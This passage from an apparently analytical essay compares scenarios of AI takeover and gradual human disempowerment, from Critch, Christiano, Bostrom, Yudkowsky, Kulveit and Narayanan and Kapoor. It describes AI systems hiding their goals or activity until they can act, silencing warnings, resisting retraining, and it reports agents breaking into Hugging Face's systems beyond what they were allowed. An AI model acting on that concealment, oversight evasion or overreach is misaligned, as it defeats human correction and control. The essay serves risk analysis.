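Christiano found the Production Web's ending puzzling and asked, in the discussion that followed Critch's essay, what had happened to the shareholders. If every company's AI really served its owners, the companies would still automate everything, trade with one another and produce as efficiently as they could. Competition explains why they produce so much, but doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. If drinking water were running out, an AI chief executive that served the owners would work as hard to secure water as to secure parts for its factories. At the very least, it would warn the board that all the companies were heading for disaster. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, so competition was not the root of the problem.

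Critch replied that the drift happens with the board's consent. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

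*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes the prediction that market forces will push firms to release models even when the firms know internally that outsized harm is probable.

Faster growth makes Critch's reply more persuasive. Suppose a company stops for three days to consult its board. Rivals that double their capacity every year would gain about 0.6 per cent on it, while rivals that double every month would gain about 7 per cent. A company might put up with the smaller loss indefinitely, but not the larger one.

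Christiano objected that an AI that keeps a board content from one decision to the next, while moving further and further from what the board wants, is a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He noted that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them. Critch doubted that a nearly aligned system would tend to correct itself.

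Christiano has the better argument about starvation. Critch explains why directors would loosen their control, but not why an AI that served them would say nothing as the water ran out. The AI would stay silent only if its goal was already wrong or became wrong along the way. Critch also shows why owners might leave a wrong goal uncorrected even after an AI had warned them about it, which Christiano's stories need to explain too. Shulman sided with Christiano, but he also thought competition would be the main reason for giving inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

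### Whether a bargain could stop it

Companies that faithfully serve their own owners can still leave all the owners worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) showed this in *The AI Layoff Trap* with a model of firms that replace workers who are also customers. In their example, replacing $100 of wages with AI saves a firm $70 but costs the industry $35 in lost sales. If ten firms share the market, the firm that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, and the firm continues until the added difficulty costs it $66.50 per task ($70 minus $3.50). All ten would earn more if they stopped at $35 ($70 minus the full $35 loss). They all know this, but each still automates almost twice as much as would be best for the group, because doing so is more profitable for it whatever the others do.

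A voluntary agreement fails for the same reason, which supports Critch's claim that boards could foresee the harm and still not stop. More competitors make the problem worse, and a monopolist would not have it. But the owners in the model lose profits rather than their lives. The harm also comes from lost customers, who would matter less once automated companies traded mainly with one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also found that a tax on automation could remedy the problem by bringing firms back to the level of automation that is best for all of them.

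Such a tax needs a government that can enforce it. Shulman argued that a handful of governments would be enough to stop the Production Web. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40 per cent of the world's output, and their share of the AI and computing industries was larger still. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than preventing their own extinction. He expected leaders to use this power if their AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about a coming extermination.

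Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would lose control over AI by competing with each other, until people died out. He gave at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. Shulman's reply is convincing if the advisers are honest and the leaders have time to negotiate. But the flash economy might give the leaders only a few months, and a wrong goal could make the advisers dishonest.

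### What it costs to look after people

Critch also believed that systems which ignore human values would outcompete those that respect them. Christiano thought the advantage was far too small for that. He considered an owner who reinvests only 95 per cent of their income, to spend more on people, while owners on average reinvest 99 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, but the owner would still be about 5,000 times richer than at the start. The loss depends on how much the economy grows, not how long that takes, so a fast takeoff would not in itself make it larger.

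In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) got a bleaker result from a simulated economy in which generosity puts an agent at a much greater disadvantage. AI agents grow barley or hops, trade with each other to make beer, and decide how much of it to send to humans and how much to invest in expanding their farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution and revises it after every round. Agents first instructed to give humans at least half the beer soon lost out to more selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer when agents refused to trade with those that didn't share, but it eventually collapsed. It lasted longest among "pragmatic" agents, which shared and excluded non-sharers only while they had a large enough majority.

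Giving away half the beer halves what an agent can invest, whereas Christiano's generous owner invests only about 4 per cent less than the average. Chassang also assumes that humans have no control at all, so his simulation tests whether AI systems would keep looking after people who had already lost control. Successful agents in his model multiply. He notes that this apparently did not happen in 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. He thinks it more plausible that ideas spread between agents.

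Critch himself argued that a group focused on efficiency could develop within a culture that valued people. Rival cultures would copy the group to keep up, and the similar groups on both sides would then cooperate well enough to overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked why these groups would do better than people who cared about human welfare and invested just as hard. He also asked for a concrete example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating like this. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. Owners who cared about people would accept that deal too, so the example doesn't show that indifference to people is an advantage.

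Markets can also discourage an AI from neglecting its owner. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that cares partly about its firm's profits and partly about a proxy, such as passing a test without doing the real work. When agents everywhere neglect real work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents return to it.

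However, neglect also raises the risk of a shared disaster that would destroy profits but not test scores, which makes real work less attractive. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of neglect. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures, which implied a low level for now, but these figures are guesses. The restraint also works through wages, so it would offer little protection in an economy that no longer employed people.

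Whether helping people puts AI systems at a disadvantage may depend on how much those systems still need people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled AI systems that compete to multiply. Systems built on the same technology can all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Competition can therefore favour helping people over the long run, even though it slows the systems' growth in normal times.

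The benefit disappears if the systems can restore themselves, or if people can't tell which ones have been helpful. It can also disappear if AI systems that can keep growing without human help become so numerous that each receives very little. Lo and Zhao also found that even when competition favours some helpful behaviour, it may not favour enough for people to survive.

This helps show when each side is right. For roughly the first six months of the flash economy, DAOs need human companies for computing power and construction, so people could reward the useful DAOs and cut off the rest. People lose that leverage once the DAOs have their own mines, factories and defences. Competition would then favour the systems that expand fastest, as Critch feared, and human survival would depend on whether the systems' goals included keeping people alive.

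By October 2024 Critch had become much more worried about early failures. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that people would lose control of one of the first few human-level AI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50 per cent to a slower route, similar to what others call gradual disempowerment, in which people get past that stage but then let automated industries build an economy that doesn't need them.

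Critch wanted to prevent the slower outcome by strengthening industries that exist to care for people, such as healthcare, so that people would keep some economic power. A reader asked how people could protect these industries if people had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He expected most of the slower handover to happen between 2030 and 2040, which would give such industries years to grow, but in the flash economy, DAOs have deals with almost every major company within five months.

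## The view that one fast-rising system is enough

In Critch's flash economy, dozens of organisations share the breakthrough and no single system rules. In an older and better-known view, just one system improves so quickly that nobody can oppose it, then pursues its goal to an extreme that its makers never wanted. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) sets out this argument at book length. Yudkowsky also defends it, but expects the goal to go wrong in a different way.

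### How one system gets ahead

Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which the future would depend on its goal. He saw no reason to expect that goal to be humane, because a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He thought it would be technically much easier to build a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is to promote human welfare. Whatever its goal, the system would probably benefit from more resources and have a reason to remove anything that might interfere. People need the same resources and might interfere, so he thought human extinction could easily follow.

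In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before another project started one. To judge how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about a month behind in putting a person into space, four years behind with the atomic bomb, and five years behind in fitting several separately aimed warheads to one missile.

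One project could also win a slower race. In Bostrom's example, two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the system. Then the system's contribution overtakes theirs, and the rest takes three months. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches its own nine-month point, and can use that time to disable the rival project.

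### Getting what was asked for

Bostrom imagined a winning system whose goal is to make people smile, and which paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. He called this perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the stated goal in a way that violates the programmers' intentions. Each new rule blocks one method, but a more capable system can find others that the programmers never thought of.

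A wrong goal may not show while the system is weak. Another of Bostrom's hypothetical systems has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money, and the sponsor grows more pleased with each improvement. Eventually it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may conceal the idea. Its goal never changed, and its earlier good behaviour was real but gave no warning of what it would do once it was strong enough.

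A modest goal might not help either. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, describes a system whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always gain a little by counting them again, so it never has a reason to stop using resources. One reader answered that programmers who could specify "make ten paperclips" could also specify that the system should then stop and leave the world as it was. Others doubted that anyone would build a mind around maximising a single goal, since people usually settle for what is good enough.

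Bostrom's system may know that nobody wanted the electrodes, just as the police system knows the city wants less crime, although readers often assume that a superintelligence in these stories is too literal-minded to grasp what people meant by happiness. It might even study people's intentions so that it could pretend to share them until nobody could stop it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has made the same point, that such a system would probably understand what people want and not care. Better understanding of human wishes is therefore weak evidence of safety, although it does remove one way for things to go wrong.

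### Why the fear moved to inner misalignment

Bostrom's examples assume that programmers can at least give a system the goal they wrote down. Yudkowsky doubts this, and in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that even intensive training on an exact objective does not make the system itself pursue that objective.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured only what helped people pass on their genes, yet it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. The gap between what people do and what selection favoured became large only when technology advanced much faster than evolution could respond. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in AI capability to have a similar effect, with many safeguards failing at about the same time.

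He also argued that capability should survive such a change better than a good goal. False beliefs about the world lead to bad predictions, which training corrects, but training doesn't correct a wrong goal if the system still scores well on every training case. In situations unlike its training, the system may remain very competent and use that competence for something its designers never chose.

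Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution is a single case. It also had no designer who could examine early humans and change the training, as developers can with AI systems if they notice the problem in time. He did not think a well-written objective was within reach either. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that perfectly learned to maximise their ratings would learn to exploit those mistakes. Inner misalignment worries him more because it would remain even if someone wrote a good objective.

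Clarke and Martin, who expected much the same outcome from either kind of misalignment, suspected that most people who find the single-system scenario plausible share this worry. They allowed that if a system faithfully pursued a goal such as maximising production, people could recognise that goal and might be able to bargain with the system or threaten its goal early in its development. People would have little time to try this in a takeoff lasting weeks.

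### Only one chance

Bostrom observed that the number of AI failures on this scale will be either zero or one, because the first would leave nobody able to try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky traced most of the danger to the "first critical try", the moment when people first run an AI capable of killing everyone. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, so he didn't claim that alignment was impossible.

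Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises the book as arguing that a superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals, seek power to achieve them, and eliminate people without malice. It compares getting the superintelligence's values right first time to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency. In online material that *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before AI can kill people or resist correction from the time after. They say that developers have to do their work in the first period and that it has to keep working in the second.

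*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later essay by Yudkowsky about artificial superintelligence (ASI), illustrates the problem with a spacecraft. Engineers designed NASA's Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults after it reached Mars. In 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. A fault in an AI system could likewise prevent later repairs if it led the system to resist retraining.

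According to the essay, the argument also doesn't need an instant takeoff. Before the Second World War, France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. In 1940 the German army went through the Ardennes forest, where French planners had expected to have several days to respond. The invasion was continuous and the French could observe it, but they couldn't rebuild their defences before it was over.

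Christiano objected that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Irretrievability*, Christiano expected people to learn a lot by trial and error beforehand. Yudkowsky agrees that they can learn from weaker systems but doubts that the lessons will carry over. An AI that can't defeat people has good reason to behave well whatever its goal, so its good behavior is a poor test of how a stronger one would act, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

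How much carries over is a question of degree, as another commenter pointed out, and the essay's historical examples can't settle it. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission, so people do sometimes succeed at projects they can't go back and repair. Yudkowsky answers that NASA's engineers understood spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI system.

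The theory is also hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that such theories can't be falsified, and the complaint has some force here. If a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well while people could still stop them, good behaviour can't tell them apart. Bad behaviour could, and *A non-review* describes how people might see it. A system with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expected a stronger AI to replace it, and a failed attempt would warn people of the danger. But the faster capability grows, the less time a system spends in the range where it might try and fail.

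### Whether rivals would stay close

The main objection to the single-system view is that AI capability increases incrementally. Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one with almost the same military abilities. By the time the more intelligent one arrived, the world would already be changing rapidly, and it would face rivals nearly as strong.

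In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what the slightly worse system would be able to do. Yudkowsky accepted that it would exist, but not that it would have almost the same effect on the world. He noted that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers work on usefulness directly and should improve it more steadily.

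Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a small, smooth gain in an AI's ability to hide what it is doing could cause a sudden change in its behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its activity has reason to wait, because its operators would catch the rest, but once it is confident of hiding everything it has reason to act. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everybody died. If he was right, Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff would give no warning.

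None of this shows that one project would be far ahead of the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that such a lead could arise even if progress were gradual. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he argued, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the higher speeds, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage.

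He thought a project could build such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it would use everything that others published and keep its own discoveries secret. Spies and leaks would narrow the gap, but he didn't expect spying and leaking to speed up as much as the research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

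Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong", because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the second project lacks 300 of the leader's ideas and gains 100 a year, and is therefore three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, it gains 1,000 a year and could make up the 300 in less than four months. Kokotajlo estimated that the leader would still need a three-year lead at that speed, or 3,000 secret ideas.

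Whether a leader could collect that many depends on where its progress comes from. If 90 per cent of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals get them too and its lead in time shrinks quickly. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate.

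Bostrom's six-month example is like that of the two cars, because the lead stays at six months while the last stage of the takeoff takes only three. A software intelligence explosion inside one secretive laboratory might be similar, because the laboratory's own AI would make most of the discoveries. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore a strong argument against a single winner in a gradual takeoff shared by many projects, but a much weaker one in a fast takeoff, unless a rival steals the system. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. It wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might take control from within through AI-assisted lobbying.

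Close rivals might not make people safer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, which limits how long a careful leading group could wait. He also expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave people out, because they could check each other's commitments by examining their code and people could not. Yudkowsky and Soares now write of "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences". In that version, the danger requires only that AI systems can defeat people and that none of them cares enough to protect people, even if no one system defeats the rest.

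## Views that give speed less weight

Two other groups of writers think it matters less how quickly AI becomes able to defeat people, but they disagree about what will happen. One thinks people could give up control over many years through ordinary business and political decisions, without a sudden jump in capability. The other expects AI to spread slowly and stay within limits that people set.

### A society that no longer needs people

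Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these institutions' need for people to run them matters more, though it is less visible. They think AI could remove that need bit by bit, and that people might then lose their influence for good.

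Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want to earn money, and the customer pays for it with money from their own job. The suppliers don't have to care about coffee drinkers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers as pay. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, most of that pay disappears, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

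Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work, but AI may be able to do that work too. People's expectations could also speed up the change, because students have less reason to train for a profession they think AI will take over, and companies have less reason to train them. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Workers would feel better off for part of the transition, so falling wages would be a late warning.

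Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend political rights. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order, but automated forces would remove that worry. AI surveillance could also help the government stop protests before they grew.

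The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could sustain a harmful ideology without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

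These institutions may fail to keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. This would replace their income, but they would now depend on the government they used to fund, which would give it more power over them. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax. At first, people might remain rich while gradually losing influence over the economy. Later, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

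Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of AI without a sudden takeover, though they don't deny that one could happen. In their account, no AI system needs to have a wrong goal, unlike in Christiano's gradual story. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked, while competition between companies and between states rewards results that people don't want. As in the fast scenario, people may fail to correct the problem in time, and the loss of control could be permanent or even lead to human extinction.

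The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues explains why most people might lose influence better than it explains why everyone would. The owners of AI companies, or a country's leaders, might keep control of obedient AI systems long after everyone else had lost it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace owners who insist on making decisions themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite a strong starting position. That example shows that rapid growth can unseat the people at the top, but since other people replaced the aristocrats, it doesn't show that growth can leave no humans in power.

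"Gradual" here means without a jump in capability, so the process could still be quick. If AI became able to do nearly all human work within months, the reasons to replace people would all appear at about the same time. But companies and governments would still have to hand over the work, and the argument isn't enough to determine how long that would take.

### Small harms that add up

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control of the economy, possibly while it is booming. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route, in which society breaks down. She calls a risk "accumulative" if many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover, and "decisive" if the catastrophe would come as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources.

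Her example is set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

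In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligence affects nearly every part of society, and each gain in its power makes the next easier. In the 2040 story, many lesser systems each damage part of society, and the damage combines. None of them has to be superintelligent or seek power. The final collapse is still sudden, so even on this slow route people might have little time to act once the danger became obvious.

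Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world recovered. A long blackout would also shut down many of the AI systems causing the trouble.

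The accumulative route may matter more for what it does to a society before a fast takeoff begins. If years of propaganda and surveillance had left people unwilling to believe their government, and a laboratory then discovered that its fastest-improving system had a wrong goal, officials would need longer to convince people of the danger. That would lengthen the correction lag when time was short. Kasirzadeh accepts that decisive risks need attention too, and recommends both central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch for smaller harms building up.

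### Would people let it happen?

In both gradual accounts, people slide towards catastrophe as one harm leads to another, and their reactions never slow the process down. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes both accounts implausible, because history gives good reason to expect resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are now often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

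Jedlička also doubts that all countries would respond to AI in the same way. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy and could restrict AI for its own reasons. Some countries might hand over a great deal to AI while others resisted or fought about it.

Jedlička expects a sharp break in society, which he calls a "social singularity" and which could come before any jump in AI capability. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believed that superhuman AI was about to arrive might react strongly enough to change how companies develop it, or to stop them, and so help prevent what they expected. Jedlička does not claim that this would always end well, since a failed revolt might strengthen the people in power.

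The criticism is a little unfair to both accounts. Kasirzadeh does include resistance, but it leads governments to increase surveillance, and the riots in her story add to the disorder. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI and laws requiring human oversight, but expect them to be stopgaps because countries that gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind. Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

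Resistance is most likely to work while people are still needed. Screenwriters can bargain by striking because studios still need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have to act after they recognise the harm but before employers and governments can manage without them. That period might last decades if AI improved slowly, but perhaps only weeks in an eight-month takeoff. Jedlička says the reactions he describes may take years or decades, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate. His criticism is therefore a better reason to doubt a slow loss of control than a fast one, unless people react before the takeoff begins.

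### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They think people can and should keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

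In their argument about speed, they distinguish the invention of an AI method from its use. After a new method appears, somebody has to build a product with it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations often have to change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

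People adopt a technology even more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn. Some faults appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

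Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would also protect people from an AI that took its instructions too literally, because the AI would fail at less important jobs before anyone gave it a more important one. Such caution would probably catch a clumsy system, but it might miss one like Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing system, which does every job well only for as long as it has to.

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit how much power an AI system gains, whatever its goal. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system that can only read a company's accounts has much less power than one that can also move the company's money. By contrast, researchers who worry about superintelligence often assume that capable AI will gain power, so they try to make sure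 it uses that power well.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest borrowing methods from computer security and safety engineering. Each AI system would have only the access it needed for its task, and important actions would be reversible. Automatic cut-offs would stop a system that crossed a safety limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Auditors would check systems before and during use. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because the person would end up approving everything without looking, or the company would lose business to less careful rivals.

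Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly surpass people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't forecast elections much better than trained teams, because chance plays a large part and the best teams are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to be as good as possible at forecasting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood them, because they count people's tools as part of human ability. Their reply assumes that people can trust those tools. If the AI helping an election forecaster or a safety inspector is itself pursuing the wrong goal, people with AI may be no better off than people without it.

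### Would the limits hold in a fast takeoff?

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would still apply if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They argue in the guide that the limits that matter are mostly outside the AI system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They can therefore grant a software intelligence explosion for the sake of argument and still deny that people would lose control. Of the scenario's four claims, they most firmly reject the third, that correction comes too late, because they think people will have many chances to intervene between a system's development and its widespread use.

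The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied to this account in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that controlling a system is enough without aligning it.

Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. A software intelligence explosion requires only that a few AI companies use AI in their own research, which they can do even if hospitals and factories change nothing. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. But if Christiano is right that automated AI research may be only months away, most safeguards would have to work inside a handful of laboratories.

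Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view and the AI 2027 view are hard to combine, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. Writing shortly after many people had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, they also warn readers not to treat one weak model as support for their view or one breakthrough as evidence against it, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly.

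In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged some of that improvement. That May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released it, the agents' code or the records of the run. But they counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish being able to do a task from doing it dependably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they helped write, recommends measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

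Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important concession in a debate about misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed with them that AI had so far affected jobs slowly, but thought its dangers could appear quickly and might justify extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accepted that slow adoption doesn't protect people from attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. They said schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, and they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

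The same reasoning applies to an AI system that works against its controllers, because it wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it either. For example, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems gained access that the company had not given them. This shows that a system can sometimes do more than people permit, though not that it can escape every limit. The external limits have to withstand a system that is trying to get past them, and a fast takeoff would give people less time to strengthen those limits as the system improved.

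Kapoor and Narayanan recommend preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them, for instance by helping hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their computers. They think restrictions on powerful models would achieve less, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. In an eight-month takeoff, gaining a few months could determine whether a fix arrived in time, though it may seem a small benefit if AI takes decades to change society. Their own plan might also be slow, because it needs Congress, government agencies and many other organisations to work together, which they admit the US government isn't known for doing well.

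### Whether competition keeps people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push people out of decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will mostly keep them involved. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can deal with most of the exceptions.

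The example of self-driving cars is good evidence about failures that customers and regulators can see. But a company whose AI manager stops consulting the board, as in Critch's story, keeps its licence and its customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of success, which the example doesn't address.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is their prediction that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. If that happens, companies and governments will still need people, who will keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. But people would have to remain better at this work than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of safety methods includes AI systems that judge or oversee other AI systems, and the better these work, the less supervision is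 left for people to do.

They also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and raises different problems. Kulveit and colleagues expect military use to create some of the strongest pressure to hand decisions to AI, since a government that waits for human decisions may fear losing to one that doesn't. During a fast takeoff, a government might have only a few months to decide whether to take that risk.

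## Does a wrong goal do more harm as systems grow more capable?

The size of that risk depends partly on whether a flaw that does little harm in a weak system does more in a strong one. Bostrom, Christiano and Critch all rely on the assumption that it does. For example, a weak police system might lower reported crime by preventing burglaries, while a stronger one might lower it by discouraging victims from reporting them. Researchers have proved versions of this pattern for simplified worlds and measured it in small AI systems, but they have also found cases where it doesn't hold.

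### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of things that people value. People always want more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of these things, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

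They prove that if the world settles into a final state, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could cut something left out further and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

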